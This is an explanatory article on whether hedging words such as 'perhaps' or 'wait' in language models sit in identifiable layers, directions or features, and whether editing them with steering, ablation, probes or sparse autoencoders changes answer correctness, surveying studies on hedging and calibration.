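# Hedging in Language Models: Whether It Has a Location Inside the Model, and Whether Editing It Changes the Correctness of Reasoning

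## What hedging is, and what it would mean for it to have a place in the model

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a statement, such as "perhaps", "probably" or "I think". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hedge some of their answers, and models that write out their reasoning before answering also interrupt it with "wait" or "let me check". Researchers have started to examine and edit the insides of these models to learn whether hedging comes from an identifiable part, and whether editing that part changes how often the model is right.

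A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra", "I think it's Canberra" or "I think it's Sydney". The hedge "I think" appears in both a correct answer and a wrong one, and the model can also give the correct answer without it. So if someone edits a model until it stops writing "I think", that doesn't show whether the edit also corrects its wrong answers.

A model can also be wrong without hedging. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and machines express doubt, describe a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It got 67% of them wrong and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

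### Doubt, hesitation and softening

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" to linguistics in the early 1970s. He was concerned more with how well things fit a category than with doubt. "A penguin is sort of a bird" makes sense, for example, but "a raven is sort of a bird" is absurd. *Hedging*, an overview hosted by the European University Viadrina, describes how later linguists extended the term to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole claim. In 1982 Prince, Frader and Bosk, who studied how physicians talk to one another, named the two uses. An approximator changes the claim itself ("his feet were sort of blue"), while a shield changes how strongly the speaker commits to it ("I think his feet were blue"). Work on language models is mostly about shields, and models can use shields, or something like them, in at least three different situations.

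Some hedges express doubt about a fact. In people, these hedges carry information about what the speaker knows. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1993 experiment on trivia questions in which people expressed more doubt when they felt they did not really know an answer, and their later multiple-choice answers confirmed that feeling. Whether a model's "I think" is informative in the same way varies by model and task.

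Hesitation inside a reasoning trace is different from hedging in an answer. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer, and hesitation markers are the words in it that signal doubt or a re-check. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) counted "Wait" and "Actually" as signs of backtracking when Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A "wait" halfway through a calculation can change everything after it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, whereas a "perhaps" in a one-line answer is unlikely to change the outcome. A "wait" can also change nothing, if the model repeats the same step and carries on. A finding about "perhaps" therefore may not apply to "wait". Linguists make a similar distinction in speech. Paige and colleagues did not count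 "um" and "uh" as hedges, because speakers do not necessarily produce them on purpose.

The remaining occasion for hedging is politeness or caution, where the speaker may have no doubt at all. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people hedge more when they are speaking to a manager or a teacher, when the consequences are serious, and when they want to avoid blame for a mistake. A model can pick up this habit in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model towards the preferred one of two answers. Another language model, acting as judge, supplied the preferences. After this training, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55% on one benchmark and from 79% to 98% on another.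 The paper attributes the increase to the judge model's taste in style. That seems plausible, although a before-and-after count can't rule out that the model also learned some genuine caution about what it sees.

Doubt and politeness are hard to study separately because people express both with the same hedging words. No word is a hedge in itself, as the Viadrina overview stresses, so no complete list of hedges can exist. "I think it's a little odd" is probably a hedge, unless somebody has just asked "So what do *you* think?" Paige and colleagues tested how well software detects hedges in 63 spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon. GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, reached an F1 score of 0.71 (F1 combines missed hedges and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model that they trained for the task reached 0.91. An experiment that counts hedges by searching for strings therefore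 starts with a measurement error. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) adds that computational work on hedging does not separate performed hesitancy from genuine marking of doubt. If a researcher finds a difference inside the model between hedged and unhedged text, it could reflect doubt, politeness or both.

### Sounding sure and being sure

Verbal uncertainty is how unsure the model's wording sounds, whatever its internal state. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it through a listener:

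VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim, U is the utterance, C is the context, and Pr(P | U, C) is the probability that a listener would give to the claim after hearing the utterance in that context. The researchers use the example of asking which city is England's 29th largest. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener less convinced than "Bournemouth", so it has higher verbal uncertainty. In practice the listener is another language model, which scores several sampled answers to each question, and the researchers average the scores.

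Real listeners disagree widely about what probability a hedge conveys. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues review found people using and understanding "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked annotators in seven languages to put lower and upper bounds on how confident a model's wording sounded. The bounds were on average 23 percentage points apart for English and 29 for Hindi. They argue that a hedge should map to a spread of probabilities instead of a single number.

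Internal confidence is how likely the model's answer is to be right, as estimated from its probabilities, from repeated samples or from its internal activity. For a multiple-choice question, Terranova and colleagues take the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimate confidence in free-form answers by sampling further responses to the same question and counting how many contradict the original sentence. If two out of ten do, the confidence is 0.8. Ji and colleagues use semantic entropy, which they calculate by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if ten answers all amount to "Canberra", and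 about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if five are Canberra and five are Sydney.

Sampling measures estimate confidence from how consistently a model gives the same answer, so a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten scores as fully confident even though it is wrong. Correctness, meaning whether the final answer matches the known right answer, is therefore separate from both verbal uncertainty and internal confidence. An edit can change any one of the three without changing the others.

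### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, carries each layer's results to later layers but does no processing itself. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, including words such as "perhaps".

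A layer consists of attention heads followed by a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens, such as from "Australia" to the position where the answer is about to appear. Each neuron computes a single number from the token's current vector and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. Training sets the weights, which determine what every head and neuron reads and writes and stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with the question.

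The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers trying to locate hedging therefore usually look for a direction rather than a single coordinate. A direction here is a fixed vector whose presence in the activations correlates with some property of the text. The idea that concepts correspond to directions, or to small sets of them, is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces its empirical support to experiments that changed models' behaviour by intervening on their representations.

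What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, so hedging can be visible across many more layers than the ones that produce it. If layer 12 writes something that amounts to "unsure", a researcher may also find it at layers 13, 20 and 30.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer has an MLP block, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many signals must share the stream. A direction associated with hedging probably overlaps with directions for other things, and changing activations along it may affect those too.

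### Adding a direction and removing one

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Ji and colleagues collected one set of questions that a model answers with high verbal uncertainty and another that it answers with low verbal uncertainty. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over each set, took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1, which gave one vector per layer.

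Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

The vector h is the activation for one token at one layer, v is the direction, and h' is the activation the model continues with. The number a sets how strongly the edit pushes towards the property, or away from it if a is negative. The size of a means little by itself, since activation vectors are longer in some models than in others. Ji and colleagues found Qwen2.5 much less sensitive than two other models to the same values of a, which they attributed to the larger size of Qwen's vectors. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the strength as a percentage of the average vector length at the layer.

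Ablation means taking a component's contribution out to see what changes. For a direction, the formula is

h' = h − (r·h)r

where r is the direction at length 1. The dot product r·h (multiply the matching entries, then add up the results) measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that amount and subtracting it leaves a vector with no extent along r at all. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both formulas to study how models decline requests, and its authors are careful to say that they are testing whether the directions are relevant, which is less than establishing that the behaviour runs through them.

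A two-coordinate example shows how steering and ablation differ. Suppose the direction (1, 0) points towards doubt and one token has the activation (3, 4). Steering with a = −2 gives (1, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). For a token on the confident side, at (−1, 6), the same steering gives (−3, 6), which is more confident, but ablation gives (0, 6), which is closer to doubt. Steering shifts every token by the same amount, whereas ablation removes the differences between tokens along the direction. An ablation at one layer may not last, because a later layer can write the same component back in.

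Researchers can also change the weights, which makes the effect permanent, or freeze some of them, holding them fixed while training changes the rest.

### What "hedge band" could mean

"Hedge band" is a working label, not an established term, for a limited range of layers, directions or weights said to carry or produce hedging. Some similar phrases in the literature mean other things. The "uncertainty bands" in Liu and Cohan are clusters of confidence values. *Feature Hedging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concerns a fault in sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. Closer to the subject, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons that flatten the model's next-token probabilities when it is repeating an earlier sequence, and calls this a hedging mechanism. Those neurons lower the model's confidence in its next token, but this does not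 necessarily make it write hedging words such as "perhaps".

"Hedge band" could mean three things. It could be a run of neighbouring layers, say layers 18 to 24, with little effect on hedging outside them. It could be a small set of directions, possibly present at most depths. Or it could be a small set of weights, such as those of a few attention heads or neurons that write the relevant signal. Evidence for one reading may not support another. For instance, Ji and colleagues could extract reliable directions from the middle layers through to the last, which fits the directions reading quite well but the layers reading badly, because that range covers about half the model. Even a single direction may differ between layers. In Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues found that their direction for whether the model is on the right track changes sharply after layer 13, with the vectors before and after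 the break nearly at right angles.

However it is interpreted, the statement that hedging has a place in the model combines three claims that need different evidence: that hedging can be detected there, that the place produces hedging, and that the correctness of the model's reasoning depends on what is there.

Researchers usually test readability with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Readability is supported if the probe can predict, on examples it has not seen, whether the model will hedge. The probe should also beat a control, because it can score well just by memorising which words tend to appear in which class. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and measuring how well the probe learns them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that even a probe with a good score may have detected something that merely accompanies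 the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe found.

Showing that a location in the model produces hedging requires intervening there. Steering or ablation at that location should change how much the model hedges by more than an equally large change in a random direction does. Another test is activation patching, which copies activations from a run in which the model hedged into a run in which it didn't, to check whether the model now hedges. If adding a vector increases hedging, that shows the vector can cause hedging, but not that the model's ordinary hedging comes from that component. If it does, removing the component should make the model hedge less.

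To test whether correctness depends on the component, the same interventions are repeated while measuring the share of right answers. If removing the component lowers that share more than a control edit of the same size does, correctness depends on the component. If removing it eliminates hedging but doesn't change the share of right answers, that is evidence against dependence, at least on the questions tested.

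Information can be readable from a layer without helping to produce the output, and the reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the parts of the image that contain the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. A researcher who relied on probes would have picked the wrong layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into features and found that many of the features a probe relies on do little to drive behaviour, while a smaller set influences both the probe and the model. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defines a quantity as "readable" if a linear probe beats chance, and as "causal" only if an edit along the probe's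 direction moves the answer score further than matched null edits do.

### What an edit can do

An edit to a supposed hedge band can change hedging or leave it alone, and it can change correctness or leave it alone.

| | Correctness changes | Correctness stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedging changes** | Wording and problem-solving share something at this place, or the edit did general damage | The place affects wording, and right answers do not depend on it |
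| **Hedging stays the same** | The place matters for something other than hedging | The place is inactive, other parts compensate, or the edit was too weak |

The upper left cell is the hardest to interpret because a strong enough edit in almost any direction will make a model worse at arithmetic, so experiments need random directions as a control. The sign of the change in correctness also matters, since an edit may raise or lower it.

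Scoring can also make a change in hedging look like a change in correctness. If more hedging turns some answers into "I don't know", the share of right answers falls, even though the model may have lost no knowledge. In reasoning traces, less hesitation can raise the score without improving the reasoning, because the model writes less and more of its attempts finish within the length limit.

The same edit can fall in different cells of the table for different questions. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built one fixed direction from the doubt points of a single reasoning trace and added it at paragraph breaks to cut checks that do not change the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy, or about eleven questions out of 1,319. A loss that small is hard to tell from chance on a single run. On competition problems,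 the loss was 3 to 7 points at every model size. Token counts measure hesitation only indirectly, so the place of these results in the table is approximate, but the contrast between easy and hard problems is clear. Some of the checks on the hard problems were necessary, and adding the fixed direction cut them along with the superfluous ones.

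## What hedges in model outputs reveal about correctness

The simplest way to look for a link between hedging and correctness is to count the hedges in a model's right and wrong answers. This requires only questions with known answers and a reliable way to recognise hedges, so it can be done without access to the model's internals. Recognising hedges reliably is harder than finding suitable questions.

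### Counting hedges

The simplest way to detect hedging is with a word list. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) applied one to 85 interviews with four public figures, including the investor Ray Dalio. Words such as "never", "absolutely" and "everything" counted as signs of certainty, and "maybe" and "perhaps" as hedges. Chen then had a language model label all 32,625 sentences as emphatic, hedged or neutral. Of the 547 Dalio sentences that the word list had flagged as highly certain, the model labelled 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral, so the two methods disagreed on 40.8% of them.

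Some of these disagreements are easy to settle. When Dalio said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as marks of certainty. It also counted "certain" in "a certain body" and missed "sort of" in "sort of clear". A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because the method matches each word on its own.

Errors like these can also produce a false finding. Word counts gave a correlation of 0.851 between how negatively and how emphatically Dalio talked each month. The model's labels gave a correlation of 0.206, which is not distinguishable from zero. Two widely used published word lists gave nearly the same inflated figure as Chen's own. However, the data came from interviews with people, not model outputs, and Chen checked the model's labels only against a second model, which could make the same mistakes.

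A classifier trained on human labels, such as the one Paige and colleagues built, can learn some of the patterns a word list misses. But Chen points out that standard classifiers often return a single score that mixes what a speaker says with how firmly they say it, and that a text's length and formality can shift such scores.

Model judges do well when the task is narrow. Liu and Cohan asked Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite only to pick out the hedge in each sentence, and checked its answers against 300 samples they had annotated by hand. It missed no hedges, and 97% of those it picked out were real.

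Even an accurate count of hedges can change for reasons unrelated to doubt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 moral dilemmas from Reddit and scored their explanations by subtracting hedges from confidence words. When they retold the same dilemmas in the third person, the explanations scored as more confident by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in 1,200. A reader wouldn't notice such a small change, but in a large sample it can look like a real difference in certainty.

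### How often hedged answers are wrong

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They told the models to answer accurately and concisely and did not mention hedging, so any hedges were spontaneous. Each question had a clear version and an incomplete one. For example, one question is about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version is just "Of which tribe was this chief?"

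Two of the researchers coded the answers as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). At first they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After re-reading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they reached 1.0. They ended up applying the same rule, but their agreement doesn't show that the rule is the best one. Many linguists, for instance, would code "likely" as hedged.

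The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. So a hedge is a reason to check the answer, but the lack of one is little reassurance, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share was 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B and 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Sadi and colleagues report that the wording separates wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5.

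The score is so low because, in most pairs, hedging gives no information about which answer is wrong. Only the wrong answer has a hedge in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22% of pairs, and only the right answer has one in 0.753 × 0.111 = 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. (The reported 0.56 also takes account of the assertive answers.)

The 64.0% figure depends on how hard the questions were. If e is the overall error rate, Bayes' rule gives

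P(wrong | hedged) = 0.247e / (0.247e + 0.111(1 − e))

Setting the left side to 0.64 gives an e of about 0.44. This matches the study's overall error rate of 44%, which combines 39.1% on 698 answers to clear questions and 52.0% on 471 answers to incomplete ones. Suppose the models hedged at the same rates on an easier set, where they got 10% of answers wrong. About 20% of hedged answers would then be wrong, compared with about 9% of unhedged ones, so most hedged answers would be right even though they would still be about twice as likely to be wrong.

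The incomplete questions test whether models hedge more when they have to guess. On about a third of them, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong more often than on the clear versions and hedged more, in about 22% of answers instead of 14%. But hedging rose more on right answers, from 8.2% to 16.4%, than on wrong ones, from 22.3% to 27.3%, and the increase on wrong answers could be due to chance.

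These results may understate what the models can do. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedging.

### Hedges chosen by a second system

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, report a much steeper relationship between wording and accuracy. They study conflicts between a model's own knowledge and facts retrieved from a database. They asked 675 questions with four versions of the retrieved facts, some incomplete or wrong. They had the model state what the facts imply and, in a separate second part beginning "As far as I know", answer from its own knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of the second part by its wording.

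| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

The model took these hedges from its prompt. It first listed relevant facts from memory in six separate runs. A small network, which Pham and Tran had trained on statements known to be true or false, then gave each fact a confidence score, based partly on how many of the six runs had produced it. The prompt paired each fact with a phrase based on its score, such as "I am confident" for 0.8 or higher, and instructed the model to match that wording in its answer. The table therefore mostly measures how accurate the small network's scores are and how well the model conveys them. It shows that hedges can track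 accuracy closely when they are based on reliable confidence scores. Other researchers try to get the same result by training the model itself to hedge faithfully.

Even these hedges leave most errors unmarked, because Qwen used no hedge word in 67% of its answers. By the table's counts, it made roughly 990 wrong claims and marked only about 140 of them with "I believe", "not sure" or a similar phrase. If unhedged claims are ranked between "I am confident" and "I believe", Qwen's AUROC is about 0.62. That is better than 0.56, but much weaker than the gap between 79.9% and 28.3% suggests.

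The last row also shows that leaving out a hedge is different from expressing confidence. In both models, plain statements were right less often than statements marked "I am confident". A study that only separates hedged from unhedged answers would group plain and confident statements together.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning across tasks

A hedge could be informative even if a model uses it differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was around 0.9, a reader who knew this could still make use of the word. Liu and Cohan tested whether models are consistent in this way. They define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge E as

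MIC(E) = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

where the sum runs over the S sentences that contain the hedge in a model's answers to one dataset, and conf(s) is their sampling-based estimate of the model's confidence in each sentence. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its MIC is 0.7.

They calculated MICs for 13 models on 11 datasets and prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Within a dataset, a hedge's MIC predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16 depending on the model. When they applied the MIC from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The largest error, for Llama-3.1-8B, is roughly the difference between a confidence of 0.9 and one of 0.6.

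Different hedges also had similar MICs, so a reader can learn little from whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "probably". Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the MICs averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean, even though the confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

The order of the markers, from least to most confident, was more stable between datasets, but much of that stability was in whether the models hedged at all, and less of it was in which hedge they chose. Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" as one of the markers, and for most models the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher. Without "no hedge", the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. If the same holds inside the models, researchers should find it easier to locate a difference between hedged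 and unhedged text than a scale from "possibly" to "probably".

Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the shift between datasets. In several models, the MIC of a given hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with accuracy, so the same word tended to accompany higher confidence on datasets where the model got more answers right.

### Word sequences that go with confidence

Another approach is to search the whole reasoning trace for any wording related to confidence, rather than for a list of hedges. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, did this for seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then counted sequences of one to five words in the traces and used a lasso regression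 to predict that probability from the counts. A lasso gives each sequence a weight and sets most weights to zero, leaving only the most useful predictors. A second regression predicted whether the answer was right.

The same hesitation marker can accompany either lower or higher confidence, depending on the words around it. In a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "perhaps", "stuck" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence, but "options hmm", "answer wait let" and "option perhaps answer" were associated with higher confidence.

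The sequences most closely tied to confidence mostly had no weight in the accuracy regression. This fits the models' overconfidence, since wording that accompanies a high probability doesn't necessarily accompany a right answer. However, the low-confidence sequences also include "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", which come from maths problems and aren't hedges. The regression pooled five datasets, so it partly reflects which kinds of question made the model less confident, and this could also explain the weight of "perhaps".

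Ozaki and colleagues also told the models to avoid the five sequences most associated with high confidence. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in six of the seven models, and the researchers take this as evidence that the wording affects confidence. But the error also fell in five of the seven when they told the models to use those sequences, so some of the change probably came from the extra instruction itself. Accuracy also changed more than a few phrases should explain. For example, Phi-4 mini's accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 24.5% when it was told to use the sequences.

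A cleaner test changed the probabilities of the sequences during generation instead of changing the prompt. Making them less likely reduced calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning them did not reliably help, and it lowered accuracy substantially in some cases. This is better evidence that the wording of a trace affects confidence, but it gives little reason to expect that removing the sequences would produce more correct answers.

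### Why the link does not establish a cause

Hedging is also associated with errors in longer outputs. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that hedges, and words such as "alternatively", are more frequent in reasoning models' incorrect responses, even after adjusting for length. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of models classifying classroom discourse, reports that "I think" and "I realize" are more frequent in incorrect explanations, and words such as "because" and "therefore" in correct ones.

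Hedges and errors may occur together because hard questions produce both, rather than because one causes the other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of moral dilemmas offers some support for this. They collected 9,831 reasoning traces from three models, and a model judge found re-checking in 45.8% of them. When one model re-checked its view of a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that re-checking depends largely on the dilemma. A model's verdicts also agreed less often across three versions of the prompt when it re-checked under all three (37.9%) than when it never did (76.2%). Deleting the re-checks would not make the dilemmas less ambiguous, so it might not make the verdicts more stable. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these results are about stability, not correctness.

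Sadi and colleagues partly control for question difficulty with a regression that gives each question and each model its own baseline. The odds of containing a hedge were still 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. The link between hedging and errors is therefore unlikely to come only from questions that are hard for all the models, but the regression does not adjust for questions that are hard for one model in particular.

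Hedges can affect correctness when a model reads them. When Pham and Tran labelled every fact in the prompt "I am confident", Qwen's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 45.3 to 38.3. The original labels carried information from the small network, and this change removed it. But a hedge that a model writes itself might carry no information beyond what the model has already computed.

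Even when hedging is only weakly linked to correctness, a model may have better information about its errors than its wording expresses. Probes trained on activations can predict errors better than the wording does.

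## Reading hedging from activations: probes, lenses and sparse features

A researcher builds a hedging probe from a model's activations on hedged and unhedged answers, so how the researcher sorts the answers determines what the probe can learn. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a word list that contains "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and a few others, but not "I think". They skip a match if "not", "never" or a similar word appears within the three tokens before it. Liu and Cohan instead prompted a model to extract only phrases that would fit unchanged into a sentence on any other topic, and to leave out phrases that mention dates or historical records. "Historical records are unclear" would count as a hedge by the first method and probably not by the second.

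### Building a reader

The next choice is where to record the residual stream, which could be at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or at a token in the answer. The simplest method then takes the difference between the two average activations.

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates. Two hedged answers give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 3), which average (4, 4), and two unhedged answers give (0, 4) and (2, 4), which average (1, 4). The difference between the averages is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The hedged answers score 3 and 5 along that direction, and the unhedged ones score 0 and 2, so a cut-off of 2.5, halfway between the average scores of 4 and 1, classifies all four correctly.

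A linear probe finds its direction by training. The usual kind, logistic regression, predicts the probability that an answer is hedged:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels. A probe often separates the two sets better than the difference of averages because it can give less weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons.

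This flexibility also makes it easier for a probe to fit meaningless labels. The residual stream of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 2,880 dimensions. With that many inputs, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of up to 2,881 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good score on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects hedging.

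### How a band appears in the plot

Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and a band is a stretch of layers where the curve is high. Suppose the accuracy in a 24-layer model is 56% at layer 2, 71% at layer 6, 84% at layer 10, 91% at layer 14, 92% at layer 18 and 88% at layer 22. A 90% threshold gives a band from about layer 14 to layer 18, while an 80% threshold gives one from layer 10 to layer 22. With 200 test answers, each of the higher figures has a margin of error of about four points, so the narrower band's end at layer 18 could easily be noise.

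Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, drew a curve of a similar kind for three small models. They studied how models process hedges in a prompt, not how models come to write them. They took 3,114 claims, blanked out a word such as "must", and offered a strong and a weak replacement ("A) Must B) Might"). One version of each prompt ended with the letter A and the other with B. At each layer ℓ, they measured the average distance between the two versions at the last token:

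MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖h(certain) − h(uncertain)‖

MSU stands for "model sensitivity to uncertainty", and N is the number of pairs. The distance grew steadily with depth in all three models. In Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at the last, so the layers above any cut-off between those values form a "band" that runs to the end of the model. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the encoding of uncertainty is distributed across layers rather than confined to isolated ones.

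Even the rise may have little to do with hedging. Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, and the formula does not correct for length. If the vectors in Llama became twelve times longer between the first layer and the last, that alone could explain the whole increase. Also, the two versions of a prompt differ only in their final letter, so part of the distance is the difference between A and B. Dividing by the average vector length would correct for length, and swapping the order of the options in half of the pairs would help separate the effect of hedging from the effect of the letter.

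Sridhar and colleagues also found that the clusters of certain and uncertain prompts swap sides in some later layers, which they interpret as a reorganisation of meaning. But the swap could come from principal component analysis, which they used to draw the plots. This method finds the axes along which the data vary most, and the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so clusters can swap sides between plots without any change in the model's representation.

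### Sparse features for "maybe" and "wait"

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each direction responds to. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

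f = TopK(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h. Since only a few features can be active at once, many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, and researchers can use it to steer the model like any other direction.

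Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, used an autoencoder of this type on layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active at a time. They chose five features to represent hedging, re-checking and switching to another approach, based on the tokens that activate each feature most.

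| Feature | Top tokens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 253 | perhaps, maybe, possibly, probably, presumably | Hedging |
| 115608 | Maybe, Probably, Might, Possibly, But | Hedging |
| 227 | Actually, need, Wait, maybe, might | Re-checking and hedging |
| 12146 | Alternatively, Maybe, Alternate, maybe, Perhaps | Switching approach |
| 21674 | Wait, Actually, wait, Hmm | Re-checking |

"Maybe" is among the top tokens of four of the five features, and "perhaps" is among those of two. The two hedging features seem to differ partly in capitalisation, with one responding to hedges in mid-sentence and the other to hedges that open a sentence. It makes sense that hedging overlaps with switching approach, since "maybe" can propose a step, as in "maybe we can factor it", as well as weaken a claim, as in "the answer is maybe 12". Suppressing every feature with "maybe" among its top tokens would probably also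 suppress some of the model's attempts at a different approach.

The table doesn't show how much of the model's hedging these features account for. Ustaomeroglu and Qu picked them for their top tokens, so they would have missed a feature that tracks doubt without favouring any hedge word. The features also come from a single layer, so they aren't evidence for or against a band of layers. The mixture in feature 227 could come from the autoencoder. *Feature Hedging* describes how autoencoders with too few features blend together things that often occur together, as "wait" and "maybe" do in reasoning traces. Its experiments covered dictionaries of up to about 65,000 features in models with 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the problem affects this larger case.

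Ustaomeroglu and Qu then steered the model along all five directions at once on 33 prompts, mostly maths problems. On 20 prompts, the steered output contained at least one more hedge or hesitation marker, such as "wait", than the unsteered output, and on 16 it contained at least three more. The second figure is more informative, because another unsteered run would probably also contain an extra marker on some prompts by chance. Steering more strongly made the output incoherent. The counts don't separate hedges from hesitation markers or measure whether the answers got better or worse.

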